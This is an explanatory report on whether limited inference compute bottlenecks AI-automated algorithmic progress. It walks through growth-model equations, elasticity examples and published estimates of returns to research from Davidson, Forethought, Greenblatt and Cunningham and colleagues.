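# Inference Compute in AI-Driven Algorithmic Progress, and When It Becomes a Bottleneck

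## What inference compute does in automated AI research

AI companies use their own AI systems to help develop the next ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, report that these systems already help with tasks such as writing code, analysing research papers and generating training data. Some of this research seeks better algorithms, meaning ways to build and train a model to a given level of ability with less computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Human researchers found most of those improvements, but AI systems have begun to find some too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence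 Explosion?*, cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model, whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run trained models. Here, unless otherwise noted, the term means the part used to run AI systems that do AI research. These systems need chips for as long as they work. How much they contribute depends on how capable they are and how much inference compute a company can give them. A new model can raise capability suddenly, but the stock of chips grows only as fast as factories can make them and companies can pay for them.

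### The uses of a laboratory's chips

A laboratory can use a chip in four main ways: to train a model for deployment (training compute, T), to test research ideas in trial runs (experimental compute, E), to run AI researchers (inference compute, K), or to serve customers. Serving customers is technically also inference, but it supports research only through the revenue it brings in.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, find the common division of compute into training and inference too simple. Before the run that yields a named model, companies use compute for experiments at various scales, for synthetic data (training material that models generate) and for models they never release. Generating synthetic data means running a trained model, which is inference, but the output is used for training. Reinforcement learning, a stage of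 training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, also uses a lot of inference. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, therefore gives data generation its own category, alongside training, experiments, running AI researchers and external deployment.

Papers on "compute" as a limit on AI progress often use the word for different parts of this stock. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it for inference compute alone, and warns that his model cannot show whether a shortage of training or experimental compute would halt an acceleration. Whitfill and Wu use "research compute" for what this report calls experimental compute. Suppose an AI researcher designs a new network architecture in an hour and then waits three days for other chips to finish the test run. More inference compute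 would add designs to the queue without producing more results. A laboratory with the opposite shortage has idle test machines because it runs too few agents to propose experiments.

### More copies and better copies

An AI workforce can grow in number or in quality. Whitfill and Wu calculate the number of copies as A × K / c, where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is inference compute, and c is the compute that one copy needs at the outset. A laboratory whose chips run 10,000 copies could run 20,000 by doubling either its chips or its inference efficiency, which is the amount of useful work each unit of inference compute does on tasks the model can already do. Inference compute multiplied by inference efficiency gives *effective* inference compute (X), the amount of AI research labour available.

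Suppose the laboratory switches to a more capable model that needs the same compute per copy. It can still run 10,000 agents. If the old agents could write training code but always failed to work out why a large training run had become unstable, and the new ones can do both, the laboratory has gained an ability that another 10,000 old agents would not have provided. If the better model is also larger and needs twice the compute per copy, the laboratory can run only 5,000 agents.

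Whitfill and Wu's formula uses a single A for both how well algorithms train models and how efficiently models run, which assumes that the two change together. But a discovery that halves the compute needed to train a model does not necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it. This report therefore distinguishes *training efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires, from *inference efficiency*, the work done per unit of inference compute. From here on, A stands for training efficiency unless an author's own formula defines it differently.

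Standard economic models of research add all researchers up into one stock of "efficiency units", so enough copies can make up for a lack of quality. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He instead splits the stock into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency, the output per unit of compute on those tasks. He compares gains in efficiency to population growth among automated researchers. *GATE* (2025), a model of automation across the whole economy, has a similar structure, in which systems trained on more effective compute can take over a greater share of human labour if they get enough inference compute to do so.

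The Radford example is convincing for work that depends on a rare insight, but less so where a laboratory can easily check results, because a thousand mediocre attempts may produce one good answer that a reliable test can identify. So whether more copies can substitute for higher quality probably varies by task.

A laboratory can also spend additional inference compute on the copies it already has, letting each one reason for longer or work faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that the extra compute goes into more instances instead. Dean projects both number and speed. Assuming the very fast progress of the AI 2027 scenario, he expects a leading company to be running about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed at the end of 2027. The number of copies therefore means little unless we also know how fast each one works and how much compute it gets per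 problem.

### Elasticity, complements and substitutes

Economists describe how inputs combine with two measures that have confusingly similar names. A parcel company with vans and drivers will do for both.

The *elasticity* of deliveries with respect to drivers is the percentage change in deliveries when the number of drivers rises by one percent and the number of vans stays fixed. If one percent more drivers brings half a percent more deliveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

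The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose a delivery company minimises its costs. If wages rise by one percent relative to the cost of a van and the company responds by using half a percent more vans per driver, σ is 0.5. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Vans and drivers are close complements, because a driver without a van delivers very little. σ would be higher in a dense city where drivers can also go by bicycle.

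The usual way to write this down is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With V vans, D drivers and a weight w between 0 and 1, output is

F = [w·V^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w)·D^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = 1 the formula is undefined, so economists use its limit, the Cobb–Douglas function V^w · D^(1−w). As σ approaches 0, output depends only on the scarcer input. The table shows output, starting from 1, with equal weights and a fixed number of vans as the company hires more drivers.

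| σ | Ten times the drivers | A hundred times the drivers | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

At σ = 0.5, the company can never more than double its deliveries, however many drivers it hires. The ordinary elasticity, which is the percentage increase in deliveries from one percent more drivers, falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.09 after a tenfold increase in drivers and 0.01 after a hundredfold increase. Economists call this a bottleneck because more of the plentiful input still helps, but each further percent adds less. At σ = 2, the elasticity rises as the company adds drivers.

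AI research has several such pairs of inputs. Whitfill and Wu apply the CES function to experimental compute and research labour, and Tadepalli applies it to the many tasks that make up research. Capability and inference compute are another pair. Each has its own σ, so an estimate for one does not carry over to the others.

### How new ideas depend on old ones

Labour and compute only produce progress if there are still ideas to find. For that part, nearly every model in this debate borrows an equation from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier growth models had implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, and Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted them. In the form that Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, later gave it, the equation is

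Ȧ = ν · H^λ · A^φ.

A is the stock of knowledge, Ȧ (read "A-dot") is the new knowledge per unit of time, H is research labour, and ν is a constant. In the application to AI, training efficiency replaces A, and *research effort* (R), which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute, replaces H.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas they produce. If researchers working in parallel sometimes find the same thing, λ is below 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers yields only 41% more new ideas. Economists call this duplication the "stepping on toes" effect.

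The exponent φ measures the net effect of past discoveries on new ones. Earlier work can make today's researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. It can also use up the easy finds, which Jones compares to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy finds that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

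Authors define ideas "getting harder to find" differently, which causes confusion. Jones counts the new ideas each researcher produces, so by his definition ideas get harder to find when φ is below 0. Whitfill and Wu measure proportional improvement, which puts the threshold at φ = 1. Suppose φ = 0.5 and the research staff stays constant. If the staff adds 10 units a year when the stock of ideas is 100, the stock grows by 10% a year. When the stock reaches 400, the same staff adds 20 units a year. Each researcher is then twice as productive by Jones's measure, but growth has fallen to 5%. For AI, the proportional measure is the useful one because laboratories care about the factor by which their costs fall.

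When φ is below 1, steady growth in efficiency requires ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that when efficiency grows at a constant rate, the ratio of that rate to the growth rate of research effort equals λ/(1−φ), which they call the return to research. If both exponents are 0.5, the ratio is 1, and efficiency grows as fast as research effort. The return can therefore be measured from the two growth rates, without estimating λ and φ separately. But people did almost all of the past research, so using the ratio to forecast automated research assumes that AI researchers build on past ideas and duplicate one another's work much as human researchers do. Thousands of copies of one model might duplicate more work than the same number of differently trained people would, or less if they coordinate well.

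### The feedback loop

With human researchers alone, knowledge feeds back on itself only through φ. Automated research adds a second route. Higher training efficiency, together with training compute, produces a more capable model, and the more capable model helps to find further algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues name this the core feedback loop, from A to C (capability) to Ȧ. To find its strength they multiply the elasticities along the way, and then they add the direct effect of past discoveries. Writing ε(Y, X) for the elasticity of Y with respect to X, the condition is

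ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

If the total exceeds one, a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up discovery by more than 1%, so the growth rate rises. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *self-sustaining acceleration* when it happens with no growth in compute, human labour or other outside inputs. Eth and Davidson call such an acceleration a *software intelligence explosion* when better software drives it on a fixed stock of hardware. At exactly one, growth is exponential. Below one, each round of improvement still speeds up the next a little, but the growth rate falls.

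Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.3, that capability rises by 0.5% for each 1% gain in efficiency, and that discovery speeds up by 0.8% for each 1% gain in capability. The total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, and progress fizzles. If models become twice as useful to research, so that 0.8 becomes 1.6, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Nobody has a natural unit for capability, so both elasticities that involve it depend on the scale each author chooses. Their product stays the same on any of these scales, because stretching the scale raises one elasticity in the same proportion as it lowers the other.

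Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition in a form that separates what history can tell from what it cannot:

[λ/(1−φ)] × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first factor is the return to research. The second, which they consider the hardest of the three to measure, is the percentage by which research effort rises when models become one percent more capable. This is the factor that inference compute affects.

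Suppose that AI copies do all the research, that research needs no other input, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run each copy, as in Whitfill and Wu's formula for the number of copies. Research effort is then proportional to A × K, where A is algorithmic efficiency and K is inference compute, and the Jones equation becomes Ȧ ∝ A^φ × (A × K)^λ. The total elasticity is φ + λ whatever the value of K, so under these assumptions the amount of inference compute does not affect whether progress accelerates or fizzles. It does affect speed: with the same algorithms, a laboratory with twice the chips progresses 2^λ times as fast.

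That result holds only if the elasticities stay constant as capability multiplies. If capability and inference compute are strong complements, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues raise, then ε(Ȧ, C) shrinks when models improve faster than the compute that runs them grows, just as an extra driver is worth less to a company that has run out of vans. A loop with a total of 1.1 could then drop below one even if ideas became no harder to find. When does slow growth in inference compute reduce what capability gains contribute to research, and by how much?

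## The view that better algorithms make up for fixed compute

Slow growth in inference compute may not matter much if each algorithmic gain lets the same chips do more research, because the AI workforce would then keep growing without new chips. Tom Davidson has developed this argument since 2023, with co-authors on the two papers that deal with a fixed stock of hardware.

### From the 2023 framework to a fixed stock of chips

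In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, drafted for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023, Davidson asked how quickly AI would go from doing some human work to doing all of it. In his framework, capability rises continuously with training compute and better algorithms. AI gradually takes over research, while spending on chips grows and the chips improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises the forecast as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. The research organisation Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers enter their own parameters.

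Hardware grows throughout that forecast, so the forecast does not separate out what algorithms would achieve alone. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Eth and Davidson suppose that AI systems have become able to do every task in AI research and hold the stock of hardware constant from then on.

The AI workforce would be large from the start. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a frontier model of early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. This number grows with training compute. Under the scaling rule in DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, the best use of a hundred times more training compute is to make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times the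 data. Each copy then needs ten times as much compute to run, so the larger set of training chips can run ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expect the number to reach many millions within a few years.

They also acknowledge that the first systems able to do all of the research might have to reason for thousands of seconds to match one second of human work, which would shrink the effective workforce by the same factor. But they argue that this would apply only to the tasks hardest to automate. On most others, the systems would already be well ahead of people, and human researchers could concentrate on the few where AI was weakest.

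### Labour in proportion to software

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, puts the argument into three equations. Leaving out some constants, and writing E for experimental compute, they are

L = d · S

R = L^α · E^(1−α)

Ṡ = a · R^λ · S^(1−β).

S is the level of software, which covers everything that improves AI apart from more compute, such as algorithms, data and fine-tuning. L is the research labour that AI supplies, and α is the weight of that labour relative to experiments. The last line is the Jones equation again, with 1−β in place of φ, so the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster when β is higher.

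The first line carries the argument. Research labour is proportional to software, and the constant d stands for the chips that run the AI researchers. When software doubles, labour doubles on the same hardware. Substituting the first two lines into the third makes the growth rate of software proportional to S^(λα−β), which rises over time if λα is greater than β. The returns parameter r is the ratio of the two:

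r = λα/β.

This is the return to research from the Jones model multiplied by α, because only labour grows in this scenario. Inference compute enters only through d, so it again affects the speed of progress but not whether progress accelerates.

The equation L = d · S is close to arithmetic for a gain in inference efficiency, but true only by definition for a gain in capability. Eth and Davidson say software has "doubled" when a more capable model helps research as much as twice as many copies of the previous model would have. The empirical question is then how many such doublings a given discovery is worth.

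### What r means over three doublings

r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research ever done in the field. Eth and Davidson illustrate it with a simplified case in which progress consists of papers and each AI system writes one a month. The same chips run one system at the start, two after efficiency doubles once, and four after it doubles twice. The first doubling takes two papers. The table shows two versions of what happens next, one in which each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last and one in which it takes one and a half times as many.

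| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, tripling each time | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed, rising by half each time | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas become harder to find in both versions. If the number of papers needed for each doubling triples every time, it grows faster than the workforce, which only doubles, and progress fizzles out. If the number rises by half, the workforce grows faster, and infinitely many doublings would occur within eight months if the pattern continued. Over the long run, r is about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. At r = 1, the number of papers needed doubles each time, matching the workforce, so every doubling takes two months.

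Software can improve quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Starting from a doubling that takes one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that at r = 0.7 the next three doublings take 41, 55 and 74 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. At r = 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. These figures don't account for parallel researchers duplicating each other's work, which would bring both paths closer to steady exponential growth.

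### Where the estimates of r come from

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured research input by the number of distinct authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Each time that input doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems.

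Eth and Davidson raise the image-recognition figure to account for improvements it misses, giving a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower this to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers had ever more hardware when they made the historical gains. Forethought goes through similar adjustments one at a time.

| What Forethought takes into account | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
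| Better training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Hardware stays at one scale | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The least obvious adjustment is for hardware scale. Researchers who receive much larger machines may find easy improvements that only work at the new size, but with a fixed stock of chips they would run out of these improvements. OpenAI measured progress in image recognition at a fixed level of performance, which excludes such gains, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with every 9 months in Epoch's estimate. Forethought therefore multiplies r by 9/16.

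Forethought puts a range of a factor of three either way around its final estimate of 1.2 for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a probability of about 60% that progress speeds up at first. The estimate is close to the threshold, and several of the steps behind it are guesses. One step doubles r to allow for capability, and without it the estimate would be 0.6, which is below the threshold.

The starting figure is also weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that estimates of r rest on poor data and misspecified models, although much of the probability in them lies above one. Davidson has conceded part of this. In the online discussion of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* he is quoted as calling it very hard to attribute progress to compute or to researchers when both rise together. If growing compute did more of the work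 than the estimates allow, human effort did less, and r for a workforce on fixed chips is lower. (How far experiments would hold such a workforce back is a separate dispute.)

### What the simulations show

Forethought begins its simulation when AI replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies labour by 900, but the pace of software progress rises much less. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 5.5, while having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 2.8, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Together, the two changes multiply the pace by about 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28. Forethought settles on a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker systems will already have found some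 of the easy improvements.

Software cannot improve forever on the same chips, so the simulation also has a ceiling. Forethought places it between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first fully automated system, and assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software improves toward it. This range is largely guesswork, based on an estimate that people learn with perhaps ten thousand times less compute than such a system would need for training, plus rough allowances for better data and better learning algorithms.

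Forethought draws parameters at random from these ranges and finds a 57% chance that software alone compresses at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into one year. The chance that it compresses at least ten years into one is 18%. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advises against trusting more than one significant figure.

The higher of these probabilities depends more on the initial jump than on acceleration. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so achieving three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. An eightfold jump in pace would achieve that within a year, even if the pace never rose again. At the median values, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and r falls below one after software has covered a sixth of the distance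 to its ceiling. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one would require a bigger jump, or returns that stay high until software is close to its limits.

New models also take time to train, and a company whose software improves every week cannot wait three months for each training run. Forethought answers that the company can use some of its software gains to shorten the runs. In the variant of the simulation that includes retraining, the length of a training run must halve each time the pace of software progress doubles, which takes one extra doubling of software. Forethought's rough median estimate is that the pace doubles after every five software doublings during an acceleration. Retraining raises that number to six, which barely changes the headline probabilities.

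### Greenblatt's version of the test

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research has applied much the same test to language models. He asks whether, after the supply of AI labour doubles on a fixed stock of chips, the next doubling would take more or less time than the last. The answer depends on how fast algorithms have improved, how fast the inputs have grown, and how much of the improvement to attribute to labour.

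His rough figures are that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, compute by a factor of 4, and research labour by a factor of 1.6 once he discounts people who work in parallel. He also guesses, partly from informal polling, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. That gives compute a weight of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for labour. His first calculation from these numbers contained an error. The corrected version, which he accepted, takes the growth of efficiency relative to the weighted growth of the inputs and multiplies it by labour's weight:

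0.6 × ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.9.

If algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor of 4 a year instead of 3.5, the result is 0.99. Data from a different field therefore give a result close to Forethought's estimate, but just below the threshold instead of just above it.

That calculation implicitly assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency, which means halving the training compute needed for the same performance, also doubles the labour that each unit of inference compute supplies. To test this, Greenblatt supposes that halving training compute is about as hard as cutting the inference compute needed for an existing ability by a factor of 2.4. The same chips could then run 2.4 times as many copies, which after his discount for parallel work supply 1.84 times the labour. Models that need less compute also tend to be smaller and so somewhat faster, which adds another 9% and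 brings the total to 2.0.

Greenblatt calls the exact match a coincidence. He considers a wide range of values plausible for the first supposition, with a doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplying labour by anything from 1.3 to 3. The test result then ranges from about 0.4 to 1.4. Davidson argued that Greenblatt had undervalued gains in capability, and Greenblatt moved towards a rule under which labour grows with the square of algorithmic efficiency. This would double the result to 1.8, but Greenblatt raised his probability of a software-only acceleration only slightly, from roughly 50% to perhaps 60%, because Davidson had also convinced him that returns would worsen as software neared its limits.

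### When training gains do not cut running costs

Nearly all the historical evidence concerns training efficiency, but a fixed stock of chips can run more AI researchers only if each one needs less compute to run. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, training efficiency can improve faster than inference efficiency. If researchers find a way to get the same performance from a model half the size, each copy needs half as much compute to run, but training needs only a quarter as much, because the smaller model also needs half the data. When all progress is of this kind, a fourfold gain in training efficiency only doubles the number of copies, so an r measured on training is twice the r that applies to the AI workforce.

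Eth and Davidson reply that other discoveries improve running efficiency more than training efficiency. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, make models cheaper to run without making the original training cheaper. They also cite OpenAI's measurements of image recognition, in which running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. On balance, they expect running and training efficiency to improve at similar rates. The image-recognition result supports this view, but it comes from one kind of model in the 2010s, and measured falls in the cost of running language models are better evidence.

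In a further reply, Forethought tests whether efficiency gains would be enough without gains in capability. It lowers Epoch's estimate of r from 1.4 to about 1 for the Chinchilla effect, raises it to between 1 and 2 for distillation and similar techniques, and concludes that r is still fairly likely to be above one. But this calculation omits the three deductions, for experiments, hardware scale and worsening returns, that lowered the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. The same proportional cut would lower the range of 1 to 2 to between 0.3 and 0.6. The full cut is probably too large, because techniques that only reduce the compute needed to run models may depend less on large experiments. Even so, on fixed hardware, progress from efficiency alone looks more likely to slow down than to accelerate.

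### A smarter model counted as extra copies

The case therefore depends heavily on capability, and on how many extra copies a gain in capability is worth. Forethought estimates how many doublings of the workforce would be as useful as doubling the effective compute used to train the model, meaning compute multiplied by training efficiency. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5, and Forethought uses 2. Because the physical training run stays the same size, a better algorithm can produce a smarter model without producing a larger one, so the number of copies need not fall.

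Critics object that a much better researcher might achieve more than any number of copies of a weaker one. A system that understood all the published literature might find easy discoveries that people missed, and we can infer little from the record of human research teams about what it would achieve in a month. If the critics are right, the model understates acceleration.

Davidson replies that he measures capability in small steps. If a researcher one standard deviation better than average is worth three average ones, and tripling the staff speeds up progress by half, then one standard deviation of improvement also speeds up progress by half. He assumes that each further standard deviation does the same. After six such steps, progress is 11 times as fast, and the model counts one improved researcher as 729 average "copies". This does not require that 729 average people could really do the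 outstanding researcher's work. Davidson admits that translating quality into copies and letting added copies help without limit are both unrealistic, but he hopes that the two errors roughly cancel.

The exchange rate could also be too high. Davidson's median values imply that ten times the effective training compute makes research about four times as fast. He got only 2.2 times when he calculated the same quantity from a survey of AI researchers and Greenblatt's estimates of how compute turns into expertise, and he took the gap as a sign that he might have overweighted capability. Part of the gap exists because Greenblatt spends some of the compute on more and faster copies. Using 2.2 without adjusting for that would reduce Forethought's factor of 2 to about 1.1 and give an r of about 0.7.

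Any fixed rate for converting capability into research labour assumes that a given gain in capability always adds the same percentage to research labour, however few chips there are to run the better model. Tadepalli rejects this assumption and requires capability and efficiency each to improve fast enough. A fixed rate would overstate the gain if a smarter model needed many copies or long reasoning to show its advantage.

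## The view that slow growth in inference compute can weaken capability gains

Davidson and his co-authors assume a fixed rate for converting capability into research labour, but Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that the rate falls. In their model with bottlenecks, algorithmic progress depends on human researchers, AI capability, experimental compute and inference compute. They see a strong interaction between capability and inference compute, and add that if the two are strong complements, slow growth in inference compute could reduce capability's contribution to algorithmic progress. They don't estimate how complementary the two are, so the claim remains conditional.

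The bottleneck doesn't change the test for self-sustaining acceleration, but ε(Ȧ, C), the response of discovery to capability, can fall over time. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

Cunningham and Whitfill list inference compute as only one of several possible bottlenecks, which also include human labour, experimental compute, training compute and data. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, they write that they do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

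### The working formula

When Cunningham and colleagues turn to data, they use a formula in which scarce inference compute does not weaken the response to capability. They count the effective number of AI researchers, N, as

N = K · C^γ.

Inference compute K determines how many copies can run, and C^γ adjusts for their quality. The exponent γ sets how much a gain in capability C counts relative to a gain in inference compute. At γ = 0.3, a 1% gain in capability has the same effect as 0.3% more inference compute.

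AI researchers are only one input to research effort (R). A 1% gain in capability raises N by γ percent, and each percent of N raises R by ε(R, N) percent, so

ε(R, C) = γ × ε(R, N).

Nobody can observe ε(R, N) directly, so Cunningham and colleagues replace it with a share of spending. A company that wants the most research for its money moves spending between inputs until the last dollar brings the same gain everywhere. Suppose inference takes 20% of its R&D budget. One percent more inference compute then costs 0.2% of the budget. If doubling every input would double research effort, that extra spending raises research effort by 0.2%. The elasticity equals the spending share, S_K, which gives

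ε(R, C) = γ · S_K.

With γ at 0.3 and a spending share of 20%, a 1% gain in capability raises research effort by 0.06%.

The result assumes that the company judges its inputs well and can buy as much of each as it wants. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if a company misjudges its inputs, its spending shows what it believes they are worth. A chip shortage is a bigger problem for the method, because if a company cannot buy as much inference compute as it wants, the spending share understates how much another percent of that compute would add.

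### Slower growth and a weaker response

In this formula, N grows at the rate g_K + γ·g_C, where g_K and g_C are the growth rates of inference compute and capability. Slower growth in chips lowers g_K but does not change γ.

If a new model raises C^γ by half, a laboratory that also doubles its inference compute triples its effective AI workforce, while a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips increases its workforce by half. The better model multiplies the workforce by 1.5 in both laboratories, and the rest of the first laboratory's growth comes from its added compute.

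Under the working formula, a better model adds more effective researchers in absolute terms when there are more chips. A 50% increase adds 10,000 effective researchers to a base of 20,000, but only 5,000 to a base of 10,000. This difference isn't a bottleneck, because the test for acceleration uses percentages and the percentage gain is the same in both cases. In the terms of the first section, the formula sets σ between capability and inference compute to 1.

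The response of research effort to capability can still change if inference's share of spending changes, which depends on how AI researchers combine with people and experiments. If they are complements and the AI workforce outgrows the supply of experiments, inference's share falls, and γ · S_K falls with it. Slow growth in inference compute delays this fall because it keeps AI researchers scarce relative to experiments. If AI researchers can easily replace the other inputs, however, a shortage of chips makes their share of spending smaller than it otherwise would be, and research effort responds less to capability. Under the working formula, slow growth in K can therefore weaken the response, but only by reducing inference's share of total research spending.

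### An example with strong complements

The bottleneck that Cunningham and colleagues describe needs a different relation between capability and inference compute. The following example is invented to show the difference and does not come from their paper:

N = 2 / (1/C + 1/K).

This is the function from the vans and drivers example, with σ = 0.5 and equal weights. The table compares it with the square root of C × K, which, like the working formula, has σ = 1. Both start from C = K = 1.

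| Capability (C) | Inference compute (K) | N, strong complements | Elasticity of N to C, strong complements | N, square root of C × K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.09 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.33 | 0.17 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |

With strong complements and fixed inference compute, raising capability can increase N only up to a limit, as with adding drivers to a fixed number of vans. A tenfold gain in capability raises N to only 1.82, and N can never exceed 2. Over that gain, the elasticity of N with respect to C falls from 0.5 to 0.09. With the square root, the same gain raises N to 3.16, N has no upper limit, and the elasticity stays at 0.5.

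Extra chips help more when capability and inference compute are strong complements. Once capability has risen tenfold, doubling inference compute raises N by 83%, from 1.82 to 3.33, compared with 41% under the square-root formula.

Slow growth in inference compute could weaken capability gains if better models need long runs to show their advantage. A system that can plan and carry out a month of research is not much more useful than a weaker one if the laboratory has only enough inference compute to run each for ten minutes.

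This can greatly weaken the feedback loop. The illustrative loop in the first section had a total of 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, slightly above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. If the 1.6, the response of discovery to capability, falls in proportion to the elasticity in the table, the total drops to 1 once capability has outgrown inference compute by 29%. After a tenfold gain in capability on a fixed stock of chips, the total is about 0.45.

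### When the bottleneck would bind

Slow growth in inference compute weakens capability gains in this way only if σ between inference compute and capability is below 1 and capability grows faster than compute. In the example, the elasticity depends only on the ratio of C to K. If both rise tenfold, the elasticity stays at 0.5 and N also rises tenfold. Even fast growth in chips could therefore be too slow if models improved faster, and slow growth would do little harm if models barely improved.

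The growth rates of capability and inference compute are hard to compare because capability has no natural unit. A model's score can double without the model needing twice as many chips to be useful. The relevant question is whether inference compute is becoming the scarcer input in research.

Spending data alone could hide this bottleneck. In the example, the elasticity of N with respect to inference compute rises from 0.5 to 0.91 as chips grow scarce, so a cost-minimising laboratory would put a larger share of its budget into inference. Research would still become less responsive to capability, because γ would fall. At the start of the example, 1% more capability is worth 1% more inference compute, but after the tenfold gain it is worth only 0.1% more. Someone who multiplied the rising spending share by a constant γ would wrongly conclude that research was becoming more responsive to capability.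 Repeated measurements of γ on newer models would therefore be a better test for this bottleneck than the spending share.

Redwood Research has some evidence on whether better models need disproportionately more compute. The cost of running a frontier model on a single task has risen sharply, but the tasks have also become longer. For tasks of the length that a model completes half the time, inference costs roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and this ratio has not increased as models improved. Redwood Research concludes that cost is not an additional bottleneck beyond capability. This finding is reassuring about the price of AI labour, but less so for a laboratory with a fixed inference budget. If the ratio stays at 3%, the budget buys about the same amount of human-equivalent work as before on the longest tasks that models can do. A better model then helps by doing harder work, and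 the ratio does not measure how much that is worth to research.

### Better algorithms for running models

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat gains in inference efficiency (I) as a separate kind of algorithmic progress and define effective inference compute as X = I · K. Capability and effective inference compute both help improve training efficiency (A) and inference efficiency.

This adds a loop. A better model finds cheaper ways to run models, the same chips then run more AI researchers, and those researchers improve the training algorithms that produce the next model. With human labour, training compute and physical inference compute all fixed, capability accelerates if

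ε(Ȧ,C)·ε(C,A) / [1−ε(Ȧ,A)] + ε(Ȧ,X)·ε(İ,C)·ε(C,A) / {[1−ε(Ȧ,A)]·[1−ε(İ,I)−ε(İ,X)]} > 1.

The part before the plus sign represents the core loop, which runs through capability alone, and the rest represents the loop through inference efficiency. The formula holds when neither kind of algorithm could sustain an acceleration without help from capability.

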